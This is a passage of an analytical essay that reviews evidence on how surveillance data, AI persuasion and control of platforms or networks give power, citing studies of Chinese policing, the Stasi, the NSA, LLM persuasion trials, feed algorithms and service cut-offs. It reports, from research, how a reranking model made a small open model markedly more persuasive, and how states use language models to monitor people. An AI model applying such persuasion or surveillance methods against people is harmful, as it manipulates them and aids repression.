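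The evidence on arrests is stronger because the government introduced the cameras in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. It spread about 660 pilot counties fairly evenly across the provinces, and past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. Xu counted 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 in a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners. The average county had 0.13 a year, and counties with the new cameras had about 0.1 more, or roughly one extra known prisoner a year for every ten counties. That is a small number but a large proportional increase. The list certainly misses people, and human rights groups may hear of more cases in some places than others.

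By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from the cameras, but he can't tell from his data which explanation is right.

Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in the counties that completed the first phase early, as Xu's argument predicts. The combined shortfall in welfare, farm and education spending was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so the counties were not simply moving money to the police, although the change in education alone was too uncertain to rule out chance. The results for the cameras are less convincing. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected and produced 4.7% less grain, but welfare centres and school enrolment showed no clear change. Xu reads the fall in grain output as a sign of lower spending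 on farming, but output would also fall in counties that were losing farmland to new buildings.

The study also can't fully separate the effect of data from the effect of spending. The spending figures end in 2007, before the first cameras came into use, so the extra arrests could have come partly from extra police officers.

### Facial recognition and protest weather

More arrests do not necessarily mean fewer protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, examined what Chinese police forces bought after unrest and whether the purchases helped them prevent further unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and searched about three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies.

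Police in places with more unrest bought more facial recognition AI in the following quarter. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation preceded an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes the AI's effect hard to measure, because a simple comparison could make it look as though facial recognition causes protests.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. If protests are spreading around the country and two cities are equally ready to join in, but a thunderstorm keeps people indoors in one of them, the difference between the cities shows how much the weather matters. The researchers tested whether it matters less where the police already own a lot of AI. They found that one standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, though in two of the four versions of the analysis this result was statistically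 significant only at the looser 10% level. Where police had bought AI and cameras together, the effect of the weather fell by about half.

Cameras alone made no detectable difference to unrest, perhaps because somebody still had to watch the footage. This is some evidence that AI makes existing records more useful. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their new recruits worked at desks. The effect on unrest hardly changed when the researchers controlled for past police hiring, so extra officers probably don't explain it.

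The study shows that AI reduced the surges in unrest that came with good protest weather. It doesn't show that AI reduced unrest in China overall, because in average weather a larger stock of police AI made almost no difference. The AI purchases also weren't random, and police who are good at preventing protests may be good at keeping them out of the news too. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which are probably censored to different degrees. This makes censorship a less likely explanation for the results but doesn't rule it out. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

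### Living among informers

The East German secret police, the Stasi, collected much of its information through people. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) estimated how having lived among more informers affected people after the regime fell.

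East Germany's central government made almost all policy, but the Stasi's district offices decided how to watch their territory. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have the same laws and similar economies but quite different numbers of informers. The researchers compared such pairs, using only the differences in informer numbers that came from the districts' policies. As a check, they looked at the 1920s and 1930s and found that the counties that later had more informers had not differed from their neighbours in religion, voting or unemployment.

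On average, informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of a county's population, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. People who had lived in a county with one standard deviation more informers showed these differences after reunification:

| Outcome | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers (2003 and 2008) | 0.098 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote (2005 and 2009) | 4.5 percentage points lower |
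| Monthly income | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

The article that Lichter and colleagues published in 2021 reaches the same conclusion about trust.

Lower trust does not show that surveillance made people more obedient. People who suspect their neighbours find it harder to organise, which probably helped the regime, but the survey began in East Germany in 1990, after the Stasi had lost its power, so it could not measure obedience under the regime. The estimates also combine the effect of being watched with the effects of punishment, because informers' reports led to arrests, lost promotions and refused university places, sometimes for relatives of the person reported. Cameras might damage trust less, since they don't give people a reason to suspect their friends.

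### Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet and telephone traffic the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the disclosures in *Chilling Effects* (2016) to study whether people censor themselves when they learn that a government may be watching. He tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, but fell by nearly 30% immediately afterwards and then continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable change.

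The news broke everywhere at once, so Penney had no unaffected place to use as a comparison and used other articles instead. Interest in terrorism also follows events. The Boston Marathon bombing, seven weeks before the disclosures, may have raised the number of views and made the later fall look steeper.

If the fall in reading was real, it is the best evidence here that surveillance can change behaviour even when nobody acts on the records. By Dahl's measure, this effect would count as power even if the NSA never wanted people to read less about terrorism. The control would be limited, though, because the agency could not choose which articles people stopped reading.

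### Full files and little control

East Germany's rulers lost power in 1989 with the Stasi's files largely intact. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Protesters then began occupying Stasi offices, where officers were destroying some of the files.

The Stasi's main problem was predicting people's behaviour rather than gathering information. In June 1989 it had counted about 2,500 people active in opposition groups, but it could not know which of the other sixteen million East Germans would join them. The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that people often hide their opposition until enough others have shown theirs, so a small change can start a revolution in a country that had seemed quiet.

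Suppose ten people are thinking of marching. Anna will march alone, Bernd will march if one other person does, Clara if two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Anna starts, Bernd joins her, and soon all ten are marching. But if Bernd needed two others instead of one, Anna would march alone. An agency could therefore have accurate files on the other nine people, wrongly record that Bernd needs two others, and predict one marcher when all ten will march.

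Better predictions might not have saved the government. Moscow was no longer willing to send troops to support it, and after Leipzig its own forces were unlikely to fire on crowds of that size. A fair test would change what the state knew while holding its police power constant, and this case is nearly the reverse. The state kept most of its records but lost the police power behind them, and its control disappeared within weeks. A single collapse with many causes can't settle the question, but it fits the reinforcement claim much better than the distinctive-capacity claim.

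The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records failed in a different way. The records included the numbers and times of calls but not what people said. In January 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

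An analyst would start with a suspicious number, look up everyone it had called, then everyone those people had called, and then go one step further. If each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would produce

75 × 75 × 75 ≈ 420,000

numbers at the last step, nearly all of them belonging to people with no connection to terrorism. The programme also often repeated what the FBI had learned from ordinary court orders.

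Two of the Board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. A programme that has stopped no attacks so far might still be worth keeping as insurance. The Board's finding also covers only counter-terrorism, and records too crude to find an unknown plotter could easily show which official had telephoned a journalist.

### Rulers misled by their own data

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI may make this problem worse for dictators. Frightened people say what they think the authorities want to hear, so an AI system trained on their words gives officials a false picture of the country. Officials then base policy on that picture and punish people who contradict it, which makes the next round of data worse. Hayek doubted that a central planner could collect enough local knowledge. If Farrell,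 Newman and Wallace are right, a dictator also distorts the knowledge he does collect.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested part of the argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using Chinese censorship data. He found that the more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurate AI was at identifying posts to censor. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people started saying what they thought and the system had been trained on few examples of such posts. Adding more of the same data did not easily solve the problem, but data from outside the censored internet helped.

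Academic surveys have a similar weakness. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) used two experiments with more than 2,000 respondents to study public acceptance in China of four increasingly intrusive kinds of digital control. They argue that reactions depend partly on whether people know the state means to control them. But respondents who know this have a reason to be careful with their answers.

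A government can reduce the problem of people hiding their views. Xu points out that people are less likely to do so if they don't notice the repression, so a government has reason to keep most arrests quiet. It can also rely less on what people say and more on records such as ticket purchases, which can show that a petitioner is travelling to Beijing even if she praises the government online.

A misled ruler may still have a good deal of control if people are too frightened to criticise the government, whatever they think of it. Bad data matters more when the ruler needs to know how long they will stay silent, as East Germany's leaders did.

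### Language models as readers

The main argument against generalising from these failures is that earlier governments could not read most of what they collected. Suppose each of 16 million people sends 20 messages a day. A clerk who spends five seconds on each message can read 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so reading them all would take about 55,000 clerks, nearly two-thirds of the Stasi's regular staff. At 40 tokens a message, a language model would process 12.8 billion tokens a day, which would cost $1,280 if the price were 10 cents per million tokens.

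After a model has done the reading, somebody still has to check the people it flags. Suppose 1,600 of the 16 million are planning a protest, and the model classifies 99% of both planners and non-planners correctly. It finds 1,584 of the planners but also flags about 160,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred people on its list is planning a protest. Police could skip the check if they were willing to question 160,000 innocent people, but not if they needed a judge's permission for each visit. Better models would shorten the list, but people who know about the system may start writing in code.

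Recent evidence shows that officials and contractors are trying to use language models in this way. In February 2025 OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* that it had banned accounts whose users were debugging a tool to monitor Western social media for protests about China. The users claimed that their reports went to Chinese authorities, and the tool seemed to run on one of Meta's open-weight models. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) described 133,000 leaked examples for a language-model system that flags sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal to match travel bookings against police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements.

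That last idea is close to what Golden Shield already did with petitioners' tickets. None of these reports measured whether a language model led to more arrests or fewer protests, so the reply is plausible but untested.

### A company without police

Almost every effect described so far depended on someone who could punish people. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* describes police visits, arrests and online censorship as parts of the same Chinese system. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

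Xu also cites Venezuela, where in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed their names through the bureaucracy in a searchable program. Those voters' earnings later fell by 5%, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The punishment came through jobs, which a company can also withhold.

| Case | Who could punish people | What a company could do without the state |
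|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield | Police and courts | Identify the same people, but not detain them |
| Facial recognition | Police | Ban people from its own premises |
| Stasi informers | Police, prisons, universities and state employers | Dismiss its own staff |
| Venezuelan list | Officials and employers | Refuse to hire people on the list |
| Wikipedia after Snowden | The American state, though it punished nobody for reading | Uncertain |

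A very large employer that shared a blacklist with its competitors could do serious harm, but much of its power would come from controlling jobs.

Beraja and colleagues come closest to testing whether a holder without police gains power over protesters. They repeated their analysis for facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services, and found no clear effect on unrest. The reinforcement claim predicts this result, but hospitals have little interest in stopping protests and probably never tried. The companies that sold AI to the police gained commercially, but gained no measured power over protesters. Within two years of a first contract from police in an area with unrest, they had produced about ten more software products than expected, and they became more likely to export.

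The Chinese studies count against the no-effect claim and fit the reinforcement claim well. They can't rule out the distinctive-capacity claim, because no company or opposition group received the same records and tried to use them. The Wikipedia study is slightly more favourable to that claim, since readers changed their behaviour without any arrests. But they had learned that a government that could arrest them was watching. A leak showing that a company with no government contracts had recorded what people read would provide a better test. If readers then avoided sensitive articles just as much, fear of arrest could not be the whole explanation.

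## Experiments on persuasion and control of feeds

A company that cannot arrest anyone may still be able to change what people want. For example, Ana's delivery company would have to persuade the bookseller next door to her café to oppose a parking ban. It might do this better than a rival campaigner because it has records about him, a more capable AI model, or control over what he sees on his phone. Few companies have detailed records or a large feed, but almost anybody can rent a good model. Researchers have tested all three advantages in randomised trials. Most of these trials compare people who received a message with similar people who didn't, which applies Dahl's subtraction to opinions.

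### Tailoring the message

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi and colleagues, 2024; revised journal version 2025) provides the main evidence that personal data helps with persuasion. In the experiment, 820 people debated online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. Without it, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

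If half of the participants moved towards a human opponent, these odds would mean that about 55% moved towards GPT-4 and 65% towards GPT-4 with personal information. But each condition had only 150 debates, so the 65% could be anything from 56% to 72%. Human debaters given the same information were not detectably more persuasive.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a trial ten times as large and got a different result. Their 8,587 participants supplied demographic and political details, such as age, religion and political leaning, which GPT-4 used to write each person a message on one of four political issues. The messages changed people's views, but the tailored ones were not detectably more persuasive than GPT-4's best generic message. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring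 added little to a single generic message.

The largest trials are in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data: putting people's initial opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on personalised conversations, and training a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. The average effect of a conversation was about 9 points, so an organisation without the personal data would lose roughly a twentieth of the effect.

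Differences in format may explain some of the disagreement. In a conversation, the bookseller soon reveals what worries him about parking, so a model without his file can learn much of what a short file would have contained. That can't explain Hackenburg and Margetts' result, because their participants only read a message. GPT-4 may have drawn poor conclusions from the personal details in that study. According to the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the study, even leading models could not always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups. The larger trials deserve more weight than Salvi and colleagues' small one, whose result may also be partly luck, since an effect has to look large to be noticed in a trial that size.

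These trials weaken Zuboff's claim that companies can use their data to steer people, at least with messages. They count against the distinctive-capacity claim for tailored messages, but they can't distinguish reinforcement from no effect, because nobody compared a powerful sender with a weak one. They also used very little information about each person. The delivery company might know from years of orders that the bookseller's father visits every Thursday and walks with difficulty, but no trial has given a model that kind of information.

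### Bigger models and better training

Larger models are also only modestly more persuasive. In 2024, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* concluded that still larger models would not write much more persuasive messages. In the conversations tested in the *Levers* trials, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. By that estimate, a company that trained its model with a thousand times as much compute as a rival would gain about 4.8 points.

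The rival could make up much of that with better post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

Hackenburg and colleagues showed how a small organisation might make a model more persuasive. They collected about 56,000 conversations and the change in opinion after each one, and trained a model to predict which reply would persuade best. A second model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much compute to train.

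Ana's café owners' association could copy the method, but it would need outside help. The model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service. They also needed tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect such results far more easily, so records of what persuades people in general may be more useful to it than a file on any one person.

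### AI against champion debaters

The *Levers* trials compared models with each other, so they leave open whether a campaign with AI would beat one with good human speakers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper first appeared in June 2026 and is a preprint that no journal has yet peer-reviewed.

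In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

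| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

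The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

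In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first. In the earlier *Levers* trials, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

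How well an AI changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how well it changes what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the approaches the AI used, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Personal data added little to persuasion in the *Levers* trials, but it may matter more for behaviour, because a campaign could use it to find supporters to contact.

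These results count against the no-effect claim, because the AI changed the opinions and donations of strangers over whom it had no legal or economic power. It is less clear that they support the distinctive-capacity claim, because a campaign with enough money could hire more canvassers, and rivals can rent the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute rent from one company, power may shift to that company, which could decide which positions its models will argue for. Their experiments never set one AI against another, so they can't show how large that power would be.

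### Facebook's election-day message

A persuasive AI has to get people to talk to it, but a company that runs a feed already has their attention. On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, Facebook put a message encouraging people to vote at the top of about 60 million users' feeds. The message showed the faces of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the faces, and about 613,000 saw no message.

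In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message, while the message without faces had no measurable effect. They estimated that the message with faces brought out about 60,000 voters directly, and that another 280,000 people voted because a close friend had seen it.

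By Dahl's measure, Facebook's power over the average user's decision to vote was about 0.004, while the delivery company's power over Ana's Sundays was 0.7. But Facebook had this power over 60 million people at once, so we can't tell from Dahl's measure which company is more powerful.

The experiment was repeated at the 2012 presidential election by a team that included Facebook employees. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, estimated an effect of 0.24 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.44. They matched 14.5 million users who had received the messages to voting records from states with about 40% of the country's registered voters. The direct effect was therefore

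0.0024 × 14.5 million / 0.40 ≈ 87,000 extra voters

which they round to 90,000. They put the effect on close friends at another 180,000. The calculation treats the effect on users they couldn't match as zero, so the true total may be higher.

### From extra voters to a changed result

Facebook showed its message to supporters of every party, so many of the extra votes will have cancelled out. A company that wanted a particular result would choose its audience. Suppose it shows the message only to two million users in one state whom it expects to vote for its preferred candidate, and it is right about 80% of them. With the 2010 effect, the message produces

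2,000,000 × 0.0039 = 7,800 extra voters

Of these, 6,240 support the preferred candidate and 1,560 the opponent, so the candidate gains 4,680 votes. Given the margin of error in the 2010 estimate, the gain could be from about 700 to 8,700 votes. In 2000, George Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

Here the whole gain depends on personal data, which did little when researchers used it to tailor arguments. If the company chose users at random in an evenly divided state, the extra votes for each side would cancel out. A public list of party members might work nearly as well as secret or detailed data.

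The calculation assumes that all two million users open the app on election day, that the other side doesn't send its own reminders, and that nobody notices the scheme and votes in protest. A reminder is much more dependable than a change of opinion because its effect has to last only until the polls close. If the company had used AI conversations in January to change people's minds, most of the effect would probably have worn off by a November election.

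Reminders might matter more in elections that few people have heard of. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* tested them on an imitation of Facebook, with 267 people in each group. The number who had heard about a coming special election rose from 55 to 131 among those who saw reminders, and from 44 to 50 among those who didn't. The test measured awareness and intentions, so it doesn't show how many would have voted.

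A rich campaign could gain the same number of votes by canvassing. Bond and colleagues note that most ways of contacting voters raise turnout by between 1% and 10%, if they work at all. If canvassing raised turnout by 5 percentage points, a campaign would have to contact 156,000 people to gain 7,800 voters. The size of Facebook's effect therefore doesn't by itself show that the platform has a distinctive capacity. A platform's stronger advantages are that a message costs it almost nothing to send and that outsiders can't easily see who received it.

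### Switching the algorithm off, and on

A feed can also influence people by changing the order of ordinary posts. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments that showed users fewer reshared posts, or fewer posts from like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either.

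Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that taking an algorithm away from people who had used it for years was the wrong way to test its political effect. In 2023 they ran a seven-week experiment with 4,965 American users of X, without the company's cooperation. About a quarter of the users had previously chosen the newest-first feed, so the researchers could study what happened when people started using the algorithm as well as when they stopped.

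Stopping had no detectable effect on attitudes, as at Meta. But users who started were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the other party did not change.

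The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they switch it off. The algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the newest-first feed. People who started using it became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who stopped didn't noticeably unfollow anyone. Experiments that only switch an algorithm off could therefore miss most of its influence.

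This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had deliberately chosen the newest-first feed may react differently from those who kept the default, and only about 1,200 users had chosen it. The study also can't show that X's owner, Elon Musk, intended the effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, before he bought it.

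Deliberately reordering a feed can also change its users' attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds for a week, which changed how those people felt about the opposing party.

Of the three advantages, control of distribution seems most likely to be a distinct capacity. X doesn't employ its users and has no authority over their opinions, but its choice of posts changed some of their views. However, control of X's feed comes with owning the company, and no trial compared the effect of that control with what an equally rich person could achieve by buying advertisements on someone else's platform.

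### Years with one supplier

All these trials changed what some people saw while the rest of the country carried on as before. If a dominant company changed everyone's feed, politicians would adapt their speeches to it and newspapers would choose different stories. The bookseller would also hear the same arguments from his customers. These reactions could strengthen the effect or provoke a backlash, and comparing individual users would miss most of them.

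Another problem is that researchers paid volunteers to talk about politics with an AI, which most people might not do for 14 minutes in their own time. But people who consult an assistant every day for other reasons may hear its political views without having agreed to a debate. The trials did not test this situation, which is closer to the epistemic interference that Hadshar fears.

Nor does one conversation tell us much about a hundred. Suppose an assistant raises the subject of parking once a month, each conversation moves the bookseller by 10 points, and 40% of any change remains a month later. His opinion just after each conversation would settle at

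10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

from where it began. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. If he gets bored and stops listening, the effect could instead fade to almost nothing.

Most of the trials also had only one persuader. The formal work on rival investigators suggests that an opponent with the same evidence could remove much of the persuader's advantage, so a company's influence may depend more on having no rivals than on its skill at persuasion.

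A better trial would assign whole towns at random. Researchers could find 60 small towns that are due to vote on a local question, such as a parking ban, and offer residents of 40 of them a free AI assistant for three years. In 20 of those towns, everyone's assistant would come from one supplier and favour the ban. In the other 20, residents could choose between suppliers that took different sides. In the last 20 towns, supporters of the ban would instead get the assistants' value in cash, to spend on canvassers and newspaper advertisements. The researchers could also vary at random whether an assistant remembered personal details. They would compare the votes, then withdraw the assistants and see whether opinions went back to what they were before.

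Residents would have to know that their assistant might take sides. Knowing this may weaken the effect less than one would expect, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Keeping people in the trial would be harder. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative ways of ordering posts on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it between July and September 2024, 5,294 still had it the following January. People who depend on a dominant company can't leave so easily, so even a three-year trial might underestimate the company's influence.

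## Cases where providers or states cut off access

Whoever runs a network can sometimes cut off people who depend on it and can't easily leave. This is the most visible way to use control over a network, so there are public cases to examine.

### Watching a hub and closing it

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states use their power over networks. Networks tend to grow unevenly, so that most connections run through a few hubs. A state that can give orders to whoever runs a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") and cut off its adversaries (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs legal authority over the hub's operator and domestic institutions that allow it to give that particular order.

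Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It links over 11,000 banks, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and SWIFT complied. Iran's oil exports fell steeply, but European countries also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from losing access to SWIFT.

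Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. The United States can oblige companies at the internet's hubs to hand over information, but it lacks the domestic institutions to order them to cut other countries off. They therefore expected the United States to be able to monitor internet traffic but not block it, and to be able to both monitor and block payments through SWIFT if its allies agreed. America's wealth and army are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. But the difference comes largely from law, so the comparison doesn't show that a hub gives power by itself.

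Allies' agreement may matter less than Farrell and Newman thought. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran over European objections, and SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks, apparently because of the threat of American penalties.

Farrell and Newman argued against scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. If that happens, people refused by one hub can use another, so how much a refusal matters depends on the alternatives available to its target. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, reflects this limit by defining weaponized interdependence in terms of a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system".

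### Six refusals

SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept much of Ukraine's army online after the Russian invasion of 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, where Starlink did not work, and asked Elon Musk to switch it on. He refused, saying that SpaceX would otherwise be complicit in a major act of war. Musk's biographer first wrote that he had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this. Musk also said that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, but no government had ordered him to refuse. Ukraine had no comparable service, and the attack failed. Ukraine attacked the fleet with sea drones again the next month. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

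In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions prohibit American companies from providing services to him. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that Khan had been disconnected, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended services to the court itself. The court did not withdraw the warrant, and later that year it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

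In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, investigated using its own business records, without reading the customer's files. In September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft could stop Unit 8200 from using its cloud but could not prevent it from continuing elsewhere, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

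**Nayara Energy** is an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it in July 2025, and within days Microsoft blocked its staff from their email and other services. Nayara switched to an Indian email provider and sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for the services and that European sanctions did not apply in India. Microsoft restored access about a week after the cut-off.

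**AI chips for China.** Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those made in Taiwan. Chinese companies have bought weaker chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits, turned to domestic makers such as Huawei, rented chips abroad or used smugglers. The controls have changed repeatedly. In 2025 the US government blocked sales of one of Nvidia's weaker chips, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then said it would allow sales of a much stronger chip.

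China has far less AI compute than it would probably have bought without American export controls, but the effect on its models is uncertain. An American government centre estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of about two months, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*. Nobody knows what the gap would be without the controls. Even a large gap would mainly show that the United States had reduced China's *power to* build AI, since the controls have not obviously changed anything else China's government does.

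**OpenAI and Cursor.** In August 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers, for about 60 billion dollars. OpenAI then gave notice that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November, under a clause that let it cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken them before. Cursor already offered alternatives, including Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Cursor's co-founder said that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*), though he had good reason to play down the loss.

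OpenAI never carried out the threat. It extended access in November and reached a new agreement on 2 December, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement also gives more developers access to OpenAI's Astra models. The threat may have won OpenAI the protections, or both companies may have wanted the business. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, but neither motive is confirmed.

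### Anthropic and the Department of War

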